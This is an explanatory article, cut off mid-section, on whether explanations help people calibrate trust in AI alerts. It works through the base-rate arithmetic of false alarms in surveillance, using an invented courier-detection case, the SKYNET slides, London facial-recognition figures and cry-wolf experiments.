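# Do explanations help people judge AI recommendations? Trust, false alarms and intelligence analysis

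## What are calibrated trust, explanations and false alarms?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to show users why a system produced a particular output. It matters most when a person must decide whether to act on a system's recommendations. Intelligence analysis is a standard example. A system searches more records than any staff could read and marks a few people, objects or events as possible targets, and an analyst then decides which of them to investigate further. Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, attributes the appeal of such systems to the fact that demands on American intelligence agencies have grown faster than their capacity for decades.

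In an invented example, a system scores travellers by their phone records, bookings and bank transfers to find couriers who carry money for an armed group. It raises an *alert* whenever a score passes a set *threshold*, here 0.80. A man the analyst has never heard of scores 0.87. She can open a file on him, which will take days of work and intrude on the life of someone who may have done nothing, or she can dismiss the alert and perhaps let a courier through.

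### Trust and reliance

The analyst's trust in the system is separate from her reliance on it. In *Trust in automation*, a review whose definitions later studies still use, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, in this case acting on the AI's recommendation. Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow, which they often don't. The analyst may trust the alert but drop it because forty others are waiting, or doubt it but pursue it because she worries more about being blamed for missing a courier than about wasting a week. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor guide to what people will do with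 the next alert.

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the system is. Lee and See show it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. Trust above the line is overtrust, which leads people to use automation where they shouldn't. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Trust below the line is distrust, which leads people to refuse automation that would help them. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

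It is not enough for trust to match a system's capability on average. Lee and See add resolution, which is how precisely trust tracks differences in capability. An analyst with poor resolution trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one about equally. They also add specificity, which is high when trust depends on the particular function in use and on current conditions. For example, the courier system might be reliable on bank transfers but weak on phone records, or it might have become worse since the group changed its phones. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, makes a related distinction between trusting a model and trusting a single prediction. An analyst who knows that three alerts in ten are true has well-calibrated trust in the model but still doesn't know whether the alert about this man is one of the three.

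The system's output is right or wrong and the analyst accepts or rejects it, which makes four combinations.

| | Analyst accepts | Analyst rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Error caught |

*Overreliance* is accepting a recommendation that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting one that is right. One source of overreliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system even when contradictory evidence is available.

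The table also shows how hard it is for a person to improve on the system's accuracy. An analyst who accepts every output is exactly as accurate as the system alone. For yes-or-no decisions, she improves on it only if she rejects more wrong outputs than right ones. Researchers use the term *complementary performance* when a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

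Reliance concerns how the analyst uses the system, whereas signal detection theory compares the system's alerts with the facts. The theory is a framework for judging how well a detector separates signals from noise. If the man is a courier, an alert is a *hit* and no alert is a *miss*. If he is an ordinary traveller, an alert is a *false alarm* and no alert is a *correct rejection*.

These counts give four proportions that are easy to confuse. The *base rate* is the share of people examined who are real couriers. It depends on the travellers, so a better system would not change it. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of ordinary travellers who trigger an alert. *Precision* is the share of alerts that are true. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) calls this the positive predictive value. The *hit rate* is the share of real couriers whom the system flags.

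The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary travellers whom the system wrongly flags, though the name is easily misread as the share of alerts that are false. When couriers are rare, a system with a low false-alarm rate can still send the analyst mostly false alarms, because ordinary travellers so outnumber couriers. Du and colleagues warn of a similar confusion between hit rate and precision. The hit rate is the share of real threats that the system flags, while precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real threats. An analyst with an alert on her screen needs to know the precision, and she can't work it out from a vendor's quoted hit rate of 95% alone.

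The number of false alarms also depends on the threshold people choose. A lower threshold catches more couriers but flags more ordinary travellers, and a higher one does the reverse.

In this kind of work, the analyst sees only the alerts, not the cases the system misses or correctly rejects. For her, overreliance means pursuing a false alarm and underreliance means dismissing a hit. Explanations shown beside an alert can help her avoid only those two errors, so they can't help her find a courier the system missed.

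### What an explanation can look like

In this research, an *explanation* is information shown with a system's output about why the system gave that output. Explanations can take quite different forms, and the man's alert could come with any of them.

A *feature attribution* shows how much each input contributed to the output. Beside his name, the analyst might see a call on 3 March to a number linked to the group (+0.30), a one-way ticket (+0.18) and eleven years with the same employer (−0.12). In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can look over this list before deciding whether to believe the prediction.

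LIME produces such a list for any classifier without looking inside it. It makes many copies of the man's record, each with some entries removed, and uses the system to score each copy. It then fits a simple linear model with a limited number of inputs to those scores, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The model's coefficients become the weights on the screen. Formally, LIME picks the simple model *g* that minimises L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *f* is the real system, π is the closeness weighting, L is the weighted squared error between *f* and *g* on the altered copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

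Instead of weights, the screen could show a similar past case, such as a courier whom police arrested last year and whose calls and route resemble this man's. Gunning (2017) gives an example from a team at Rutgers University in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides on the research programme he managed at DARPA, the US defence research agency. The team's system labels a face as angry and supports the label by showing some faces that are similar to that face and others that are not.

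A *counterfactual* explanation names a change that would have altered the output, such as "without this call, there would be no flag." In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose explanations that give the input values that led to a score, and the other values that would have led to a specific different score if everything else had stayed the same. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is told that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Such statements are fairly easy to establish because, as *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) points out, one can change the inputs and observe the output.

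But counterfactuals can also mislead. Several can be true at once. If the weights above are roughly right, removing the ticket would also bring the man below the threshold, so an analyst who sees only the sentence about the call may think the call is the whole case against him. Wachter and colleagues also note that a counterfactual describes what a belief depends on, and the belief may be nonsense. For example, if someone trusts a person because she is a Capricorn, it is true that they wouldn't trust her if she had a different star sign.

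A *written rationale* puts the reasons into a sentence. In Gunning's slides, the caption on a picture of a bird identifies it as a downy woodpecker because it is black and white with a red spot on its crown. For the courier case, the rationale might read, "Flagged because he called a known contact of the group two days before buying a one-way ticket." This form of explanation is the easiest to read but the hardest to check against how the system actually works.

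A *confidence score* is the system's stated probability that its output is right, which is different from an explanation. Gunning contrasts a bare label, "This is a cat (p = .93)", with one that mentions fur, whiskers and claws. The score gives no reasons, so even a user who knows a lot about cats has none to check against her own knowledge. It may still be useful. If nine in ten alerts with a score of 0.9 turn out to be true, an analyst can sort her queue by score without understanding any of the alerts.

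A *faithful explanation* describes what actually produced the output, and explanations in any of these forms may fail to do so. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that complete faithfulness is often impossible without handing over the entire model, so they aim for local faithfulness, which means that the explanation matches the model's behaviour for cases close to the one at hand. If the score depends on the inputs in a very irregular way near this man's record, no short list of weights will be even locally faithful. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME generates its altered copies by sampling, which introduces uncertainty into the explanation itself. Written rationales can be even less faithful. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that preceded Gunning's programme, suggested using story generation to "rationalize" plausible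 explanations of a system's reasoning, but a plausible explanation is not necessarily faithful.

### The hope behind explainable AI

DARPA's programme is the best-known statement of the purpose of explainable AI. The agency published its call for proposals in August 2016 and launched the programme in May 2017, according to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019). Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation. The premise was that the most accurate methods, especially deep neural networks, tend to be the hardest to explain. Some teams modified neural networks to learn features people can recognise. Others built models with a more readable structure, or explained a model's outputs without examining its internal workings, as LIME does.

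One of the two problem areas in DARPA's call is almost identical to the invented case. Algorithms search large bodies of data and recommend items to analysts, who must choose which to pursue. The algorithms "often produce false alarms that the analyst must prune", and the analyst must also notice when the algorithms' models go out of date. DARPA predicted that effective explanations "would greatly help with all of these tasks".

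DARPA's stated goal was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Appropriate trust is close to Lee and See's idea of calibration. DARPA told applicants in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that an explanation did not have to persuade anyone it was correct, but did have to provide an understandable rationale for the machine's decision. The agency also expected systems to convey their uncertainty, and intended them for users who know their own field but are not experts in AI.

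The argument depends on that last assumption, which Ribeiro and colleagues state most clearly. They say that people usually know something about the subject, and once they understand the reasons for a prediction they can use that knowledge to accept or reject it. In their example, a classifier sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. Anyone who sees that list knows that something is wrong. By the same logic, an analyst who learns that the alert about the man rests on a call to an airline's booking line will dismiss it. Hood uses the term "XAI hypothesis" for the general idea that AI will work better with people if it gives more interpretable recommendations.

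The hypothesis holds only if the explanation is faithful, because otherwise the analyst is judging reasons that played no part in the alert. She must know enough to recognise a bad reason, and then act on it. Bad reasons must also tend to accompany wrong alerts, and it is not obvious that they do. Suppose the number linked to the group belongs to a garage, and the man called it about his car. The attribution is faithful and any investigator would take the reason seriously, but the alert is false. Only a fact from outside the system's data would clear him, and the explanation helps only if it prompts her to look for that fact. Reasons of any quality might also make her more willing to accept alerts, in which case she would pursue more of the hits and more of the false alarms.

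Gunning and Aha accept that finding out how explanations help the people who use them requires experiments with human subjects, because inspecting the explanations can't settle the question. They planned to compare users who saw explanations with users who saw none, users who saw partial ones, and users of a conventional system that could not explain itself. The proposed measures included whether users found the explanations clear, could predict the system's behaviour, and made better decisions. An analyst could give an explanation the highest rating for clarity and still pursue exactly the same alerts as before.

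## Why are most surveillance alerts false?

When targets are rare, the share of alerts that are true can be very small even if the detector is good. The analyst's job gets harder as that share falls.

### How rare targets swamp a good detector

Suppose the courier system examines 10 million travellers, of whom 100 carry money for the armed group. Its hit rate is 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100 couriers. Its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, so it also flags about 10,000 of the other 9,999,900 travellers. The analyst's queue holds about 10,090 names. Only 90 of them are couriers, so precision is 90 / 10,090, or about 0.9%.

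Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result in general form. Let *b* be the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of all travellers who are couriers and trigger an alert is *bh*. The share who are ordinary travellers and trigger one is (1 − *b*)*f*. Precision is the couriers' part of the total:

precision = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

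With *b* = 0.00001, *h* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.001, this is 0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.00099999), or about 0.009.

Improving the hit rate barely raises precision. A system that caught all 100 couriers would still have a precision of just under 1%. For half of the alerts to be true, the system could flag only 90 of the 9,999,900 ordinary travellers, a false-alarm rate of about 0.0009%, or nine people in a million. That is more than a hundred times lower than 0.1%.

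The base rate matters just as much. The table keeps the same detector and changes only how common couriers are.

| Couriers among travellers | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |

A vendor could therefore test the system honestly on a group with many couriers, report that nine alerts in ten were true, and sell it to an agency that would find fewer than one in a hundred true. Du and colleagues give a less extreme example from airport security. If an alarm is right 95% of the time whether or not a bag contains a threat, and 1% of bags contain one, then 16% of its alerts are true. They say people find this calculation hard partly because they may have to guess the base rate, and may neglect it altogether.

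Laboratory studies can mislead for the same reason. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, simulated subway baggage checks in which 30% of the images contained a forbidden item, in line with earlier benchmarking studies. The most reliable detector in the experiment was set to flag 27 of every 30 dangerous bags (a 90% hit rate) and 7 of every 70 harmless ones (a 10% false-alarm rate), so about four alerts in five were true. Among the 10 million travellers, a detector with the same rates would flag 90 couriers and about a million other people. Someone who learns to trust alerts in the laboratory has learned from cases with a far higher share of real threats than she would meet in a search for couriers.

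An alert is still useful evidence. It raises the chance that a given traveller is a courier from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112, roughly 900 times higher, although the traveller is still almost certainly innocent.

### Choosing the threshold

An agency that raises its alert threshold gets fewer false alarms but misses more threats, as the settings for Zhou's 80%-reliable detector illustrate. One version of the detector labelled its higher-confidence alerts "Danger" and its lower-confidence ones "Warning". In every 100 images, 30 of which contained a forbidden item, the two grades together flagged 24 dangerous bags and 14 harmless ones. An operator who acted only on "Danger" would have faced 5 false alarms instead of 14, but those alerts would have covered only 17 dangerous bags.

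A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. The curve runs from flagging no one to flagging every traveller, which catches every courier but also raises a false alarm for everyone else. A better detector catches more couriers at the same false-alarm rate, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

Decision theory offers a rule for choosing it. Let *p* be the probability that a particular person is a target, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. If the system raises an alert, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FA, because the alert does harm only if the person is innocent. If it stays silent, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. The alert is the cheaper option when

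*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If the two errors are equally bad, the system should flag only people who are more likely than not to be targets. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, it should flag anyone whose probability exceeds about 0.1%, even though almost everyone near that threshold will be innocent. A queue full of false alarms may therefore result from a deliberate and defensible choice. In the example there are about 111 false alarms for every hit, so the alerts as a group are worth raising only if a miss is at least 111 times as bad as a false alarm. Alerts just above the threshold are normally less likely than average to be correct, so justifying them would require a higher ratio.

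The rule works only with a real probability, and the score on the analyst's screen may not be one. Every alert in her queue has a score of at least 0.80, yet fewer than one in a hundred is true. This can easily happen if engineers trained the system on a sample in which couriers were common. The man's score of 0.87 doesn't mean there is an 87% chance he is a courier unless someone has checked the scores against a population where couriers are as rare as among real travellers.

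The costs are even harder to estimate. The agency is held responsible for a missed courier, whereas most of the harm of a false alarm falls on a stranger who may never learn why his bank asked questions, so an agency left to itself has a reason to set C_FA too low. The rule also treats each case separately, as if the agency could investigate as many people as it liked. If one file takes three working days, 10,090 files would take one analyst almost 140 years. Even with a staff of twenty, a false alarm wastes three days of an analyst's time and delays the file on a real courier further down the queue.

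### From computer security to counterterrorism

The best-known early statement of this problem for automated detectors comes from computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered software that searches a network's logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that produced a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, so 20 records in a million, or 0.002%, belonged to an intrusion.

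Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would need a false-alarm rate of 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. With a more realistic hit rate of 70% and the same false-alarm rate, about 58% of alarms would be true. Axelsson also calculated that if the site's only security officer put up with 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be true, because at most two a day could be real. He concluded that the main limit on such a system is how well it suppresses false alarms, and that designers should compare false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to find. Comparing them with the number of harmless events makes almost any system look good.

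Axelsson then compared this requirement with published test results. Several systems had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, and some of those also missed more than 30% of intrusions. A few came close to the requirement, mostly systems that look for the signatures of known attacks, but he doubted that their results would carry over well to real networks. His own inputs were partly guesses. He called the probabilities subjective, and he counted every intrusion as the same kind of event. But his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures, because harmless records outnumber intrusion records by about 50,000 to one. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, returned to the argument two decades later and called for researchers to analyse false positives as closely as true positives.

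Axelsson himself writes at one point of a "50% false alarm rate" when he means that half of the alarms are false. An actual 50% false alarm rate would mean flagging half of all harmless events, or about 50,000 false alarms a day in his scenario.

Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, applied the argument to terrorism in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies had become interested in searching large collections of personal records for patterns that might reveal a plot. Businesses already used similar methods to find likely customers and fraudulent card payments. Jonas and Harper argued that businesses have many past cases to learn from and that their mistakes cost little, such as the price of a letter sent to the wrong customer. Terrorist attacks are few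 and differ from one another, so a model has little to learn from, and each mistake puts an innocent person under investigation.

Their objection goes further than Axelsson's. The low base rate would make even a good detector produce many false alarms, and they doubted that anyone could build a good detector for terrorism. They preferred to start from known suspects and follow their connections to other people. That approach raises the base rate, because a known courier's associates are much more likely to be couriers than travellers in general are.

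A committee of the US National Research Council, which advised the federal government on science, came to a similar view in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). It concluded that identifying terrorists automatically through data mining was neither feasible nor a desirable goal for developers. It expected even well-run programmes to produce many false positives, most of them about law-abiding people. The committee did see a place for data mining in helping investigators, provided that agencies treated a match as a reason to look further and not as a finding about the person.

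Both publications predate modern machine learning, and detectors have improved a great deal since. Better detectors lower the false-alarm rate, but terrorists are still rare, and improving the detectors doesn't supply the past cases that Jonas and Harper thought were missing.

### The SKYNET slides

The closest public example to the invented courier system is SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 2015 *The Intercept*, an American news site, published NSA slides that Edward Snowden had leaked. According to the slides, the agency applied machine learning to records of phone use and movement in Pakistan to find people who behaved like al-Qaeda couriers. The slides gave a false-alarm rate of 0.18% at a threshold that missed half of the couriers, and 0.008% for an improved version that also missed half.

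The slides also named the person with the highest score, Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. They labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and his reporting involved travel and contact with militants. That work would produce some of the same phone records as a courier's. If his denial is true, the case resembles the call to the garage in the invented example, and an accurate explanation of the score would have made the false alarm more convincing.

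Much of what people now believe about SKYNET comes from its critics. In a 2016 article in *Ars Technica*, Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup suggested that the programme might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people in drone strikes. This was an inference from slides that described a way of ranking phone users and reported tests of it. The slides did not document any strike that followed from a score, or how much other evidence the agency would have wanted before a strike.

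The criticism of the statistics is better supported. According to the article, the programme analysed the records of 55 million people. A false-alarm rate of 0.18% would mean about 99,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.008% about 4,400. Those figures alone aren't enough to calculate the precision, because the number of real couriers is unknown. If there were 1,000 and the better version caught half, about one alert in ten would be true. If there were 100, it would be about one in ninety. Patrick Ball, a statistician who works on human rights, also warned in the article that the NSA had very few known couriers with which to train and test the model. A hit rate based on so few people could be far from the truth, so even these estimates of precision may be too high.

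### Why London's figures look so different

Live facial recognition produces some of the best public data on surveillance alerts, and according to official figures, most alerts in London are true. Cameras scan the faces of passers-by, and software compares each face with a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses a list of about 17,000 people, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). A target is anyone on the list, and a false alarm is an alert that matches a passer-by to someone else's photograph.

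The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 10 false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, which it calls a false alert rate of 0.0003%. Eurasia Review's *When AI Cameras Invent A Journey Nobody Took*, citing the force's annual report, gives a total of 2,077 alerts for the same year, so about 0.5% of alerts were false. This percentage is more than a thousand times higher because it divides the ten errors by the number of alerts instead of the number of faces.

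The Metropolitan Police has not published a 2026 edition of that report, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, but its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment. The entries from January to 7 September add up to about 2,400 alerts, of which the force confirmed 13 as false. One of those came from Harlesden High Street on 26 June, when the cameras scanned an estimated 5,414 faces and raised six alerts. The record gives the false alert rate as 0.018% because it counts the one false alert against all the faces scanned, but one in six of the alerts was false.

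The British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, had a much worse result with a similar error rate. By June 2026 their trial at London stations had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against the technology.

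| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Met, January to 7 September 2026 | about 4 million | about 2,400 | 13 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Met, Harlesden, 26 June 2026 | 5,414 | 6 | 1 | 0.018% | 17% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

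One alert is too few to estimate the railway system's precision, but the comparison shows that the false-alarm rate per face isn't enough to judge whether to believe an alert. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the railway trial went on to scan more than 500,000 faces, at a cost of £320,000, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that a six-month Met trial of fixed cameras in Croydon scanned 470,000 faces and also had one false alert, but contributed to 173 arrests. The two trials had nearly the same false-alarm rate but differed in how many people the cameras correctly picked out, which depends on who is on the watchlist, who walks past and how many of them the software recognises.

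The Met's high precision fits the formula. In the year to September 2025, roughly one face in 1,500 led to an alert that the force counted as true, so watchlisted people were much more common among passers-by than couriers are among the 10 million travellers. The false-alarm rate, 0.0003%, was also about 300 times lower than the invented courier system's, and below the 0.0009% that system would need for half of its alerts to be true. Recognising a face is also easier, because the software has a photograph of the person it is looking for, whereas the courier system has only a pattern of behaviour that many innocent people share.

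The official figures also have weaknesses, since they depend on the force's judgement of which alerts were true. The 2026 record lists about 40 alerts as true but unconfirmed. If all of these were false, the false share would rise from about 0.5% to about 2%, which would still be low. In an undated tally of earlier deployments, Big Brother Watch put the false share of the Met's matches at about 85%, and said that the force had sometimes recorded matches as true without further verification when officers had not stopped the person. This older tally doesn't describe the current system, but it shows how much results can vary within one police force.

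An alert counts as true if the passer-by is on the watchlist, which includes people under court-imposed restrictions as well as people the police want to arrest. If a "target" instead meant someone whom officers went on to arrest, precision would be at most about 46%, because the Met made 962 arrests in the year of the 2,077 alerts. Neither definition is wrong, so a precision figure is unclear unless the reader knows which one was used.

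The deployment records also don't include how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed, so they can't be used to calculate a hit rate. False-alarm rates can differ between groups, and an overall rate doesn't show this. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, eight of the ten people the system wrongly flagged in the 2025 figures were black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few to establish a bias or rule one out.

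### When a mostly false alert is still useful

Defenders of low-precision systems can accept this arithmetic and still want the alerts. The courier system narrows 10 million travellers to about 10,000 while keeping 90 of the 100 couriers, which no human staff could do by hand. If an alert triggers only a quick second check, the agency can dismiss most of the false alarms before they do much harm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma for computer networks. Acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper instead proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to them.

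The reply depends on C_FA being low. If a clerk can check each alert in one minute, all 10,090 take about 170 hours, or roughly a month's work for one person. That is little work for a list that contains 90 couriers. Under the cost rule, a quick check justifies an alert at a very low probability. Facial recognition suits this approach well, since an officer can compare a face with a photograph in moments and drop the matter if they don't match.

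A quick check of an alert helps only if it can tell guilty people from innocent ones. An analyst who looks again at a suspected courier's phone records will find the same call that caused the alert, and she may take it as confirmation although she has learned nothing new. Facts from outside the system's data could change the odds that he is guilty, but they may take days to find. A search that turns up nothing won't show whether he is guilty either, because a careful courier could leave the same clean record as an innocent traveller.

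It also fails when the check is easy for the agency but a burden on the person being checked. According to Eurasia Review, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged in a 2023 complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid that staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false facial-recognition match. The search may have taken staff only a few minutes. Repeated screening adds to the burden. If the courier system ran every week, it would wrongly flag about 10,000 travellers each time. Over a year, that would mean about half a million people if the errors fell on different travellers each week, or the same 10,000 people flagged every week if the errors repeated.

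Finally, clearing a person may not erase the alert. Eurasia Review argues that when a reviewer rejects a mistaken link between two sightings, the correction has to reach every report and searchable record that repeats the original claim. Suppose the analyst dismisses the alert about the man within a minute, but a copy has already gone to the border police. The next officer to search for his name will find that an intelligence agency once flagged him as a possible courier, and may treat that as a separate reason for suspicion.

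## How do people respond to alerts that are usually wrong?

Unreliable alerts can lead people to dismiss a true alert (underreliance) or accept a false one (overreliance). Experiments have found both mistakes, sometimes in the same people within the same session.

### The cry-wolf effect

The *cry-wolf effect* is a weaker response to alarms after many false ones. People may react more slowly or ignore the alarms altogether. The name comes from the fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours stayed at home when a real wolf came.

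Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, distinguishes *compliance* from *reliance*. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to hold back as long as no alert comes. Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, to cover acting on any advice from a machine.

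Ideally, each tendency would depend on a different kind of error. False alarms should make people slower to act on an alert, because they lower the share of alerts that are true. Misses make the absence of an alert less trustworthy, so they should make people watch more closely between alerts. The invented courier system is wrong about 10 of the almost 10 million travellers it doesn't flag, or about one in a million, while more than 99 in 100 of its alerts are false. A sensible analyst would ignore the unflagged travellers and doubt every alert until she had checked it. Her doubt does harm only if it leads her to dismiss true alerts that were worth checking.

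*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms do more damage than misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge and pressing a key if its reading left the safe range. The gauge was designed to require mental arithmetic. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, one had an alarm prone to false alarms, and one had an alarm prone to misses. Each faulty alarm made 32 errors in 80 trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect. The table shows how well the students told real failures from normal readings (*d′*) and how long they took to respond to a failure.

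| Alarm | True alerts | False alarms | Misses | *d′* | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

Students with the device prone to false alarms did worse on the gauge than students with no alarm, even though the device caught every failure. They agreed with 93% of true alerts, but took about 1.7 seconds to respond to one, compared with 0.4 seconds in the group with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they were checking the gauge first. Even so, they accepted 35% of the false alarms.

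False alarms also changed what the students did while the alarm was silent. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But they tracked the ball less accurately in quiet periods than the group with the perfect alarm, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and may lower trust in the whole device. Misses had a narrower effect, because students with the miss-prone alarm watched the gauge closely but still responded to the alarm as fast as the group with the perfect one.

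The evidence that false alarms are worse than misses comes mainly from the gauge task, since tracking performance did not differ to a statistically significant degree between the two faulty alarms. Each group also had only about eight students. In the false-alarm-prone device, 56% of alerts were true, a far higher share than in a search for couriers.

Some caution is justified even when a detector raises no alarm. In Zhou's simulated baggage checks, people whose detector was right 70% of the time said in interviews that they felt compelled to check every image it had marked as safe. They had good reason to, because about one in six of those bags contained a forbidden item.

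### When false alarms don't reduce trust

The cry-wolf effect doesn't appear everywhere. In the United States, conflict alerts warn air traffic controllers that two aircraft may come too close to each other. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks around 497 of these alerts and found that 47% were false. The control centres with the most false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts or slower responses, which suggests that controllers had not learned to ignore the alerts. Those centres did not have more aircraft flying too close together either.

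The study also found that controllers often acted before the alert came. A controller watches the same aircraft as the software and can usually see whether two of them are converging, so she can respond to the danger without trusting the alert. The courier analyst has no such view because she knows of the man only through the alert.

Air traffic data also show that false alerts are hard to count in real work. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at the centres that handle aircraft between airports were a nuisance, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based these estimates partly on how often and when controllers responded. An alert that a controller wrongly ignored could therefore be counted as a nuisance, which would hide the behaviour that the cry-wolf effect predicts.

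A mine-detection experiment at Dalhousie University in Canada, published in 2023, found no effect of the false-alarm rate on trust in an automated aid. Fifty people looked for mines in 340 sonar images, with advice from the aid and from a supposed human teammate whose answers the researchers had scripted. For half of the participants, the aid raised a false alarm on 25% of the images and missed a mine on about 6%. For the other half, the researchers reversed those rates. Over the session, trust in the aid fell by about the same amount in both groups. Participants whose aid raised fewer false alarms did trust their teammate more, and only they became more confident in themselves.

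One likely reason is that participants did not learn after each image whether a mine had been there. Dixon's students saw the screen flash green or red after every trial, so they knew how often the alarm had misled them. Without that feedback, someone looking at an unclear sonar image can easily mistake a false alarm for a mine she failed to see. The researchers also suggest that their description of the aid may have made its errors seem more understandable. They had told participants that it compared objects with a database of known mine features, which gave people a reason why a working system might flag a rock. The published results cover only questionnaires about trust, so they don't show whether people followed the aid's advice less often.

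### Why people miss rare targets

People can also miss targets because targets are rare, even when no system has raised a false alarm. In a 2005 visual search study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that it also affects trained radiologists and airport security officers.

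*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers needed much more evidence before they said "target present", a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The average shift may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a pattern that can arise when journals favour striking results.

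Part of this shift is reasonable. The cost rule for choosing a threshold can be rewritten in terms of evidence. Let the *likelihood ratio* be how many times more probable the evidence is if a target is present than if it is absent. With base rate *b*, a searcher should answer "present" when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (C_FA / C_miss)

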